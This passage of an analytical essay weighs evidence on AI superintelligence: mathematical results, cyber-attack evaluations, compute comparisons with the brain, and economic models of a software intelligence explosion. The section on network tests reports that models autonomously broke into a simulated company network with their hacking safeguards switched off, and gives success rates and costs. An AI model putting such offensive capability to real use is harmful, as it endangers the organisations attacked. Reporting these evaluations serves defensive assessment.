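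The actual map has only 16 terms. Someone who knew which 16 to use would still have about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> maps to try, which would take some 740,000 years at a billion a second. *Jacobian Conjecture* (Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen) shows that a few simple properties explain which terms appear but not their coefficients. Even a very good guess about the form of the answer would have left a long blind search, so the model probably used more of the problem's structure than those properties.

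Tao's explanation starts from school algebra. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic, and a typical cubic with factors *A*, *B* and *C* comes from three such products: *A* times *BC*, *B* times *AC* and *C* times *AB*. This is why the map sends three points to the same place. The rest of the argument restricts the multiplication to a suitable three-dimensional set, and Tao admits that he has no fully satisfying geometric reason why one step works. His post appeared within days of the announcement, so people could understand the result. Its ingredients were familiar, so in Boden's terms it may be a new combination of old ideas.

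This makes better judgement a more likely explanation than speed, but volume may have contributed too. The model could have tried thousands of sensible constructions before one worked. To find out, researchers could count its failed attempts, or give an older model the same question and a hundred times as many tries. Answers are easy to check, so the older model's mistakes wouldn't matter. If it also found a counterexample, the newer model's advantage would mainly be efficiency. Mathematicians might also have found a counterexample sooner if they had known one existed, since people who expect a conjecture to be true may not look very hard for one.

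### Four thousand problems at once

The Jacobian conjecture was a single success, which isn't enough to calculate a success rate, but OpenAI's October 2026 release allows a rough estimate. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that an unreleased model had produced solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, and that OpenAI withdrew the three preprints because of a sign error. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

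That is a success rate of about 9%, counting partial progress. The total is large because the model tried so many problems. At the same rate, 400 problems would have produced only 37 results. But the number of problems does not explain how the model solved any particular one, since trying 4,000 problems once each does not give it 4,000 chances at the same problem. A weak model might have solved none of them. Genewein and colleagues mention that many of the manuscripts include proofs that a computer can check, so at least those results are more than arguments that look convincing.

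A model can try and reject many approaches before it answers a single prompt. To test whether the newer model has better judgement or just makes more attempts, OpenAI could give an earlier model the same problems and the same total compute, and then increase the compute. The earlier model might gradually solve most of the 372 problems, or it might stop at the easiest hundred. The second result would be evidence that the newer model has better judgement.

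A comparison with people would have to account for why each problem is still open. Experts have tried and failed for decades to solve some open problems, but hardly anyone has worked on others. To test this, mathematicians could spend a week each on a random sample of the 372 problems. If they solved most of the sample, the model's advantage would be its ability to work on thousands of neglected problems at once, which is closer to collective than to quality superintelligence.

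### A network test that went from never to always

AI systems improved sharply at computer hacking in 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. Its successors, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in without human help in every run they completed. That was 11 runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Ana Maria Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure fault, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

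The conditions favoured the models. The institute switched off their safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The test therefore does not show that a member of the public could use the model to break into a real, well-defended company.

Going from no successes to nothing but successes may not reflect a new ability, because breaking into a network is an all-or-nothing result that depends on many steps. The security company Irregular tested both generations on short tasks. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at 94% of the tasks that simulated network attacks and 85% of those that involved finding and exploiting flaws, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 100% of both. Suppose a full attack consisted of 20 steps of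 each type, and one failure ended it. At those rates, Sol would complete about 1% of its attacks and would probably fail a dozen in a row, even though it could usually do each step. GPT-6 Astra would nearly always succeed.

An earlier, easier 32-step network test by the institute also showed gradual progress. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, while Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 and finished the attack in three of ten attempts. A later version of Mythos finished it in six of ten, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

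Reliability may not be the whole explanation. Constantin also reports that the Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen any model do in its earlier network tests. If Sol had no way to discover a route nobody had planted, making it more careful would not have helped. Real agents can also recover from a failed step, so the calculation above may exaggerate how much a small weakness matters.

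The institute could find out whether Sol lacked reliability or a particular ability by starting it at different points in a successful attack. If Sol got through every stage at least sometimes, it lacked only reliability and should eventually break in with enough attempts. If it always got stuck at the same stage, it lacked some ability that the stage required. Giving Sol extra attempts would be a fair test, since an attacker can easily tell when a break-in has worked. GPT-6 Astra's typical successful run cost $429, so the institute could give Sol a hundred times that amount and see whether it ever succeeded.

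Both Astra models always succeeded on this test, but GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper than its predecessor. The median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4, and the median cost fell from $429 to $168.

### Uneven abilities

The same generation of models is much less impressive at other tasks, some of them closely related. In Irregular's tests of avoiding detection, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time, barely more than the older GPT-5.6 Sol at 51%. GPT-6 Astra also failed to attack fully hardened targets. The network result is therefore harder to extend to companies with active defenders, where an intruder would need to avoid detection.

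GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, but only 39% on a new version that used flaws from the previous three months. *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?*, a post on the blog of the company Noze, reports both scores. The model's training data may have included descriptions of the older flaws, or the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. Testers could separate these explanations by asking security experts to match old and new flaws for difficulty. If the model still did much better on the old ones, much of its perfect score would be due to memory.

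AI systems also still have difficulty controlling a body. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave language models ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. A large majority of adults would presumably do better at most everyday physical tasks. The result fits Chilson and Schwitzgebel's prediction of "strange intelligence". But moving a body is only partly an intellectual task, so a superintelligence might still be clumsy.

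The total of 61 could have several causes. If the model had the same chance of success in every episode, three tries would give it about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. If it always succeeded at six of the tasks and almost never at the other four, extra tries would hardly help. Slow thinking could also be responsible, because a robot can fall while the model is still writing out its reasoning. Testers could check this by pausing the simulation while the model thinks. If the model then succeeded at nearly everything, faster chips might be all it needed, but if the robot still fell over, the model would need better judgement about how bodies move.

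## How much of the difference comes from computing power?

A data centre draws millions of times as much power as a brain, and its signals travel millions of times faster. This hardware advantage is a common reason for expecting machines to surpass people. It is easily confused with the resource gap, which is the difference between the resources a system needs for a job and those it can get. If a data centre can do as much calculation as a million brains, but a problem needs as much as a billion, the machine has far more computing power than any person but only a thousandth of what it needs.

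### A brain and a data centre

Shane Legg, who helped devise the Legg–Hutter score and co-founded Google DeepMind, compared the two in a podcast episode, Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). These are his figures:

| | Brain | Data centre | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 watts | 200 megawatts | 10 million |
| Weight | a few pounds | several million pounds | 1 million |
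| Signals per second on one channel | 100 | 10 billion | 100 million |
| Speed of signals | 30 metres a second | 300,000 kilometres a second | 10 million |

Legg concluded that human intelligence is "absolutely not" the upper limit. People cannot outrun a dragster or lift more than a crane, and he expected that machines would come to surpass us in thinking too. He allowed that some problems may be so hard to compute that a superintelligence would not do much better at them than we do.

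The four ratios cannot be multiplied into one overall advantage, and two of them, signal speed and size, partly cancel. At Legg's figure for the speed of nerve signals, a signal takes about five thousandths of a second to cross a 15-centimetre brain, while light takes a millionth of a second to cross a 300-metre building. If distant parts of the machine have to exchange signals at every step of a thought, its speed advantage is a factor of 5,000 rather than ten million.

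Extra power also does not produce an equal amount of extra calculation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's growth, describes a data centre at New Carlisle that serves Anthropic. It has an electrical capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and a computing capacity equal to roughly 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. One H100 performs very roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, which is within the range of estimates for a brain. If one chip can do the work of one brain, the data centre can do the calculation of about 700,000 brains with enough power to supply 55 million. The figures differ because each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, uses about 80 times as much power as a brain.

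### Six advantages that grow with compute

Genewein, Legg and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems that grow with more compute or better hardware. The first three are the speed of input and output, the speed of internal processing, and memory. A system that reads several books in seconds could also take in sensor data and control machinery at high rates, if it had suitable equipment. Today's models have already memorised large parts of the internet, and the researchers think memory is still far from its technical limit.

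The other three come from the fact that an AI system is a program with stored data. It can move to a better or more economical computer, perhaps even while it is running. Its owners can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, and can pause a copy or restore it from a backup. Copies can also share what they learn. Developers can train the others on one copy's stored experience, or average the changes that learning makes to each copy's parameters. However, a record of someone else's decisions does not always show the reasons for them. A video of the road may show a driver braking without showing what the driver saw in the mirror.

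People have some input speed, processing speed and memory, so the first three advantages are differences of degree. Exact copying is a difference in kind in Adler's terms, because machines can do it and people can't do it at all. Fifteen years of training produces one surgeon, but a company that trains one good model can run as many copies as its chips allow. This advantage doesn't require faster or better thinking. Computing power determines how many copies can work at once, but it isn't what makes copying possible, since even an old laptop can copy a file.

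Genewein and colleagues also mention disadvantages of digital computing. Analogue computation, which works with continuously varying quantities as neurons partly do, could in principle use less energy. Digital systems also have to convert signals whenever they interact with the physical world.

### Speed, copies or size

The owner of a data centre can spend the same compute in several ways. Suppose it performs 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, somewhat more than New Carlisle, and a mind of human ability running at human speed needs 10<sup>15</sup>. Then

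*n* × *s* × *m* = 10<sup>21</sup> / 10<sup>15</sup> = 1,000,000,

where *n* is the number of copies, *s* is how many times faster than a person each one thinks, and *m* is how many times more calculation each puts into a single step of thought. A larger model has a higher *m*. Some of the possible choices are:

| Copies | Speed of each | Calculation per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | human | human |
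| 10,000 | 100 times human | human |
| 1,000 | human | 1,000 times human |
| 100 | 100 times human | 100 times human |

The second row happens to match the contest in Genewein and colleagues' definition of ASI, in which ten thousand or more experts work on one problem for ten years. Ten thousand expert-level minds at a hundred times human speed would do ten years of thinking in about five weeks, and the definition allows the machine a year. A million minds at human speed would do the same amount of work in that time, but no single mind would have more than five weeks to follow a line of thought. Either group could meet the definition with no member better than a human expert, if the members worked well together and did not have to wait for experiments.

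Making a model larger is less flexible than running more copies. An owner can start or stop copies quickly, but a larger model needs new training and usually more data. Genewein and colleagues note that a smaller model with enough training data has outperformed larger ones that had too little. They also report that performance often follows approximate power laws, in which each tenfold increase in compute brings a similar proportional improvement. If each tenfold increase cut a model's errors in predicting text by 10%, a thousand times the compute would cut them by 27%. The same compute could instead run a thousand copies of the smaller model. But Du and colleagues found that some abilities appear only when this error falls below a certain point, so the copies might never gain them.

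### How much calculation does a brain do?

The figure of 10<sup>15</sup> could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Bostrom's estimate was 10<sup>17</sup> and Moravec's was 10<sup>14</sup>. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) discusses a more detailed estimate by Joe Carlsmith. He multiplied the number of signals that pass through the brain's synapses each second, 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup>, by the number of operations a computer might need to reproduce the effect of each, 1 to 100. This gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. A data centre that performs 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second could therefore run between 10,000 and 100 million human-speed minds.

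*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues that 10<sup>14</sup> is more than enough, because using the brain's methods should take far less work than simulating its neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them. Similarly, 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s could imitate the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz, well enough to play its games. A programmer who later wanted a perfect imitation struggled to make it keep up on a 3-gigahertz computer, which ran a thousand times faster than the console.

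The analogy is a good reason to expect savings in computing power, but it doesn't show how large they would be, because nobody knows the brain's methods well enough to program them. On the forecasting website Metaculus, 108 people gave a median estimate of 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second for what a human-level system would need five years after the first one is demonstrated. They may have been imagining a very large language model, which could match people on a test without being as efficient as a brain.

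AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* measures the brain's communication instead of its arithmetic. TEPS stands for "traversed edges per second", the number of links in a network that a computer can follow each second. Under several assumptions, the paper estimates the brain's performance at between 0.18 × 10<sup>14</sup> and 6.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> TEPS. A computer whose processors spend most of their time waiting for data could match the brain's arithmetic and still be behind on this measure.

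### Why copies are easier to buy than speed

Estimates of the brain's memory differ even more. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* puts what a brain has learned at no more than about 100 billion bits, or 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit on a good gaming graphics card. *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on how close brains come to physical limits, estimates about 5 bits per synapse. For 100 trillion synapses, that is 62 terabytes, 5,000 times as much.

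If the larger figure is right, memory limits speed long before arithmetic does. According to *Brain Efficiency*, a single graphics chip from 2021 could do a brain's calculations at brain speed but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. A thousand chips bought for their memory could do the arithmetic for a thousand minds. They could run a thousand copies at human speed, but could not easily run one copy a thousand times faster.

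Extra computing power is better suited to running many copies of a mind than to running one mind faster, because a chip has to fetch the model's stored numbers from memory at every step. Suppose a chip holds 100 gigabytes and can read 5,000 gigabytes a second. Reading everything takes a fiftieth of a second, so the mind can't take more than 50 steps a second, however fast the arithmetic. But the chip can use each number it fetches for many copies at once. Sharing also saves energy. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that moving a brain's worth of stored numbers across a few centimetres takes almost 3,000 joules per step, or 300 kilowatts at a hundred steps a second. Shared among a thousand identical copies, this comes to 300 watts each. A single mind running a hundred times faster than those copies would need 30 megawatts, because it has to fetch the numbers a hundred times as often.

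Engineers could avoid much of this data movement by putting memory and processing in the same place, as synapses do. But the machine would still produce heat in proportion to its speed. In the essay's example, a brain-like machine that used 10 watts at a thousand steps a second would use 10 kilowatts at a million steps and 10 megawatts at a billion. If it were the size of a brain, the fastest version would be hotter than the surface of the sun. Spreading it out would cool it, but its signals would have further to travel.

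Machines could still think much faster than humans within these limits. The 10-kilowatt version would think a thousand times faster than a brain, and according to the essay, its surface would give off heat about as intensely as current graphics chips do. The special circuits described on the companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would be faster still, but the simplest could not learn, because their rules would be part of the wiring. Such large gains in speed probably require new hardware, while running extra copies requires only more of the chips that companies already buy.

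### When copies become a collective

A million copies of an AI system are a collective superintelligence only if they achieve far more together than any human group could. *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways animal groups outperform individuals. A group may use the same method as its members with more resources, or it may use a method that no member could use alone. For example, a school of fish samples conditions at many points at once, so it can follow a gradual change across the water that no single fish could detect from its own position. This makes it more plausible that a group of AI systems could find something in a way that no member could, though following such a change is much easier than forming a new scientific concept.

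Groups also gain from averaging their members' judgements, because independent errors tend to cancel. Identical copies share many of their errors. If each judgement has a variance (a measure of how widely its errors spread) of σ<sup>2</sup>, and ρ is the correlation between any two copies' errors, the average of *n* judgements has a variance of

σ<sup>2</sup> (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

If the copies' errors are independent, their correlation ρ is 0, and averaging the answers of a million copies reduces the variance to a millionth of a single copy's. If ρ is only 0.1, the variance never falls below a tenth of a single copy's, however many copies take part, so a million copies are no better than ten independent minds.

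Developers could train copies in different specialities to make their errors less alike, but the copies would then have different parameters, so one fetch from memory could no longer serve them all. According to Genewein and colleagues, specialisation in today's groups of agents is often superficial, because the agents are the same general model given different instructions. The groups gain mainly by working in parallel. Genewein and colleagues write that it is still an open question how much identical models can add to each other beyond this.

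Coordination also takes time. Pilgrim and colleagues note that a group has to send messages, keep to a common timetable, divide the task and put the results back together. Some tasks cannot be divided. Chimpanzees can hunt as a group, but they cannot share the work of cracking one nut. A group can also do worse when its members' interests conflict and some leave the work to others. Copies with the same goals might avoid that problem but would still have to communicate.

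Suppose each copy spends a fraction *c* of its time communicating with each of its colleagues. The useful work of *n* copies is then

*n* (1 − *c* (*n* − 1)).

If each copy spends 0.1% of its time communicating with each of the others, 500 copies do as much work as about 250 that don't need to communicate. No larger or smaller group can do more, and a group of 1,001 would spend all its time communicating.

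In large human organisations, each person deals with only a few others. If every manager in an organisation of a million has ten subordinates, a report from the bottom passes through about six levels. If each level loses 5% of what matters, 74% reaches the top. With a thousand subordinates per manager, there would be only two levels and 90% would reach the top. No human manager could listen to a thousand people properly, but Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI chief executive might be able to talk to every employee. They also cite research showing that the benefit of adding agents depends on how well the task divides and how the group is organised, and that finishing sooner can use more tokens in total.

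Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper-bound estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the organisation tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own work tasks, and none met the standard it expects of employees. If every copy of a model fails at the same part of a job, running more copies will not complete it.

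### How fast the resource gap is shrinking

A system that lacks the compute for a job this year may have enough quite soon. Genewein and colleagues obtain their estimate of effective compute by multiplying three yearly rates. A dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute each year, spending on hardware grows 2.5 times, and better algorithms make the same hardware go three times as far:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25.

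They round this down to ten. Each factor is uncertain, so the product is even more uncertain. They mention an estimate of six for recent algorithms, which would raise the total to 22.5.

The first two factors imply that the world's stock of AI compute grows by a factor of 3.75 a year. Epoch AI's estimate is close, at about 3.3 a year since 2022. Its figures from November 2026 show that compute grew by a factor of only 2.6 in the latest year, while the capacity for running agents grew by a factor of 4.6. The capacity figure accounts for memory and communication between chips, so the hardware seems to be improving where *Brain Efficiency* found it weakest.

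If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, it would be ten billion times greater in ten years. For every copy of a model that runs today, companies could then run more copies than there are people. Genewein and colleagues expect the compute cost of a fixed piece of work to fall at least fourfold a year, even if spending stopped growing. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

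Actual prices have fallen faster. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or about thirteenfold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, compare this to a $50,000 car selling for $296 two years later. In one of their examples, the cost of scoring 75% on a doctoral-level science test fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. That is a fall of more than eightyfold a year, much faster than the average.

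Other estimates vary with the test and the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices fell five- to tenfold a year, and it mentions earlier estimates ranging from about threefold, on a set of competition mathematics problems, to a thousandfold. Competition between companies also affects prices, so part of the fall may not come from needing less compute.

These prices, like estimates of algorithmic efficiency, are for scores that some model has already reached. More advanced systems may need much more compute. Lower prices are also less useful in a contest. If the attackers and defenders of a computer network can both afford a thousand times as many agents, neither side gains an advantage.

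### What could stop the growth

Demand for computing power already exceeds supply. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. In November, Epoch AI found that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. Falling prices have not reduced the leading companies' computing bills, because the companies use so much more. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

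Electricity is one limit on further growth. OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Epoch AI. A company that started with one gigawatt and tripled its capacity every year would pass the world's current average electricity output, roughly 3,500 gigawatts, in the eighth year. Long before that, it would have to wait for power stations and transmission lines to be built.

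Money sets a similar limit. New Carlisle cost about $35 billion, or $50,000 for each H100's worth of compute. If the industry's spending started at $500 billion a year and multiplied by 2.5 each year, it would reach about $122 trillion after six years, close to the annual output of the world economy. Investment growth therefore has to slow unless AI makes the economy grow enormously. Genewein and colleagues accept that returns from AI could pay for more expansion but consider the size of those returns hard to predict.

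Buying more processors would not remove every technical obstacle. As models grow, moving data between memory and processors, or from one chip to another, can take longer than the calculations. Additional processors then sit idle much of the time, so a shortage of fast memory can limit a data centre that has plenty of processors.

Access to compute also depends on where a developer is. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, where Huawei has built a data centre with its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that this data centre has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest in the world. With equally good software, it could run about 70,000 copies of a model for every million at Colossus 2. Stewart cites trade data suggesting that smugglers have evaded the export restrictions by moving $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

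Genewein and colleagues suggest that the main question about scaling may be whether it "can be sustained long enough", not whether it would be sufficient. They find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, would amount to a superintelligence. The contest in their definition supports this view, at least for work that can be divided among many systems and needs no slow experiments. But their argument assumes a system that already matches a human mind, and adding chips is not enough to produce one.

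Given such a system, a large error in the estimate of the brain's computing power would matter less than which kinds of progress continued. If a human-speed mind needed 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, a million of them would need a hundred times the compute in the earlier example. At tenfold growth a year, that increase would take two years. If spending froze but hardware and algorithms kept improving at the estimated rates, it would take about three years. If algorithms also stopped improving, it would take more than eleven years from better hardware alone.

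## Could better software make up for scarce hardware?

Better software could raise companies' effective compute even if they could get no more chips or electricity. AI systems already do some of the research that leads to better software, so each improvement could help produce the next. Researchers call this feedback loop a software intelligence explosion if progress keeps accelerating without more chips or people.

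### AI labour that multiplies itself

The usual model comes from the economics of growth. The economist Charles Jones published it in 1995 to describe technological progress in general, and Ord explains how researchers apply it to AI:

d*A*/d*t* = δ *L*<sup>λ</sup> *A*<sup>1−β</sup>

*A* is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research it does with a given amount of compute, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast that efficiency rises. *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher.

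The number λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5. The number β, which is greater than 0, accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. If β is 0.5, then once the software is four times as efficient, the same researchers' yearly percentage improvement is half what it was.

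With a fixed number of human researchers, percentage growth therefore keeps falling. But suppose that AI can do the research as well as people can. The amount of labour is then the compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency *A*, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more researchers. Putting *CA* in place of *L* gives

d*A*/d*t* = δ *C*<sup>λ</sup> *A*<sup>1+λ−β</sup>.

Growth accelerates if the exponent 1 + λ − β is greater than 1, which happens when λ is greater than β. Suppose that the number of chips stays the same and that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year:

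| λ | β | Exponent | Tenth doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 months | 4.7 years |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 6.5 years | 30 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. In the first case, each doubling takes 19% less time than the one before, so an infinite number of doublings would take 5.3 years in total, at which point the equation gives an infinite efficiency. In the second case, each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before. With an exponent of exactly 1, every doubling would take a year.

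The ratio λ/β is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles, so researchers can estimate it from past progress. Growth accelerates if the ratio is above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares published estimates, including 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who argued in 2025 that automated research could cause a software intelligence explosion, put the ratio between 1 and 4. Davidson and Houlden used 1.2, based on computer vision, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Most of the central estimates are above 1, but the ranges include both rows of the table.

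Davidson and Houlden also allowed for limits to software efficiency. They gave about a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years of progress into that time.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to several fields of research. Progress in one field helps the others, and higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5% of research elsewhere made growth infinite within six years. The paper also finds that bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI takes over tasks fast enough. However, the result depends partly on progress in other fields and on a growing economy, so it does not show what software could do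 alone.

### Experiments use chips too

The basic equation treats research as if it consisted only of thinking. AI researchers also have to train models to test their ideas, which takes a lot of compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts this need for compute among the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion. If a thousand times as many researchers share the same number of experiments, most of them may spend their time waiting for results.

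*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also lists shortages of compute for training new models and for running the AI researchers. A company with a fixed number of chips has to divide them among all these uses, so running more AI researchers could leave fewer chips for their experiments.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, a standard economic measure of how easily one can replace the other. If companies use 2% more compute per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, the elasticity is 2. Above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds back research.

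The elasticity matters a great deal when labour is abundant. Suppose that labour and compute count equally, the compute for experiments stays fixed and labour increases a millionfold. Effective research effort then increases about 250,000 times if the elasticity is 2, but doesn't quite double if it is 0.5.

If the two are substitutes, growth still explodes whenever λ is greater than β. If they are complements, it explodes only if percentage improvements become easier to find as software gets better. If improvements did become easier to find, a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

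Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each of one company in one year. They first treated all research compute as one input and obtained an elasticity of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes, because companies had used more compute per employee as it became much cheaper relative to wages. They then counted how many experiments each company could run at the size of its newest models. As models grew, these experiments became more expensive even though compute became cheaper. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

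Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the compute used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments, and they acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Their first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold, when they calculated compute prices differently.

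In reply to the compute objection, Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient, so researchers could run them faster and faster on the same chips. This helps if researchers keep testing models of the same ability. But a company may use the compute this saves to build a more capable model, and experiments on that model then take as much compute as before. Whitfill and Wu therefore assume that better algorithms do not increase the number of full-size experiments.

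Smaller experiments are a more promising way to make up for scarce hardware. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand tests with the computing power that one full-size test would need. A one-time gain like this would not change whether growth explodes. But AI researchers might keep getting better at predicting results from small tests, or at choosing which tests to run. If they could tell which two of ten ideas were worth testing, they could consider five times as many ideas with the same chips.

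### Work that AI cannot do or cannot divide

Tadepalli models the period when people still have to do part of the research. The model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of AI research that a unit of compute produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the research is soon held up by the tasks that people still have to do, while improving only capability spreads the same AI labour over more tasks.

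Unlimited AI labour on half of the tasks would raise research output to at most about six times what people achieve alone, using Tadepalli's central estimate of how well work on one task can substitute for work on another. On the same estimate, the limit would be about 370 times if AI did 90% of the tasks. The last few tasks therefore have a disproportionately large effect on output.

Nobody has a complete list of research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon and from how long tasks take people. By this estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. If people do half of the work now, they would do 20% after one doubling and 8% after two. The estimate assumes that AI can do every task below a certain length and none above it, which fits poorly with the uneven abilities of current models.

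Tadepalli finds that capability is improving much faster than an explosion requires. Efficiency is closer to the threshold. Each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and an explosion requires slightly more than 2. Both rates were high enough in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain figures, but Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion. Estimates of efficiency progress differ tenfold. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so a shortage of chips could prevent an explosion even if both rates were high enough.

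Even if AI could do all of the research, there might be a limit to how many researchers can help at once. In the basic equation, every doubling of researchers brings the same proportional benefit, however many there are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Each AI experiment also has steps that must run one after another, and faster chips or better methods can shorten that sequence but extra chips cannot.

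Trammell argues that researchers also need better ways to divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. If these improve as fast as AI labour grows, the usual result holds. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than technology as a whole, the explosion is slower. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. Nobody knows which case applies to AI research. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time.

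### How long each round takes

The basic equation also assumes that each tiny gain in efficiency immediately speeds up the search for the next. In practice, AI researchers first have to design an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work. Ord calls the time for one round the generation time. If this time can never fall below some minimum, efficiency cannot become infinite by any particular date, because only a limited number of rounds can happen before then and each makes a finite gain.

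In Solomonoff's speed explosion, each doubling takes half as long as the one before (2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on), so infinitely many fit into four years. Shortening each doubling does not always have this result. If the doublings took 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year, ¼ year and so on, the first ten would take 2.9 years, the first hundred 5.2 years and the first million 14.4 years. The total would grow without limit, so infinitely many doublings would not fit into any finite time.

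Ord proves that growth becomes infinite in finite time only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. With Solomonoff's shrinking rounds, adding one unit of efficiency per round would be enough, but no finite gain per round would be enough if every round took a month.

Growth can still be extremely fast without becoming infinite. Suppose each round takes six months and adds the square of the current efficiency. Starting from 1, efficiency would rise to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 in two and a half years. Ord also notes that progress at ten times its present speed would pack a decade of research into each year, even if it never accelerated again.

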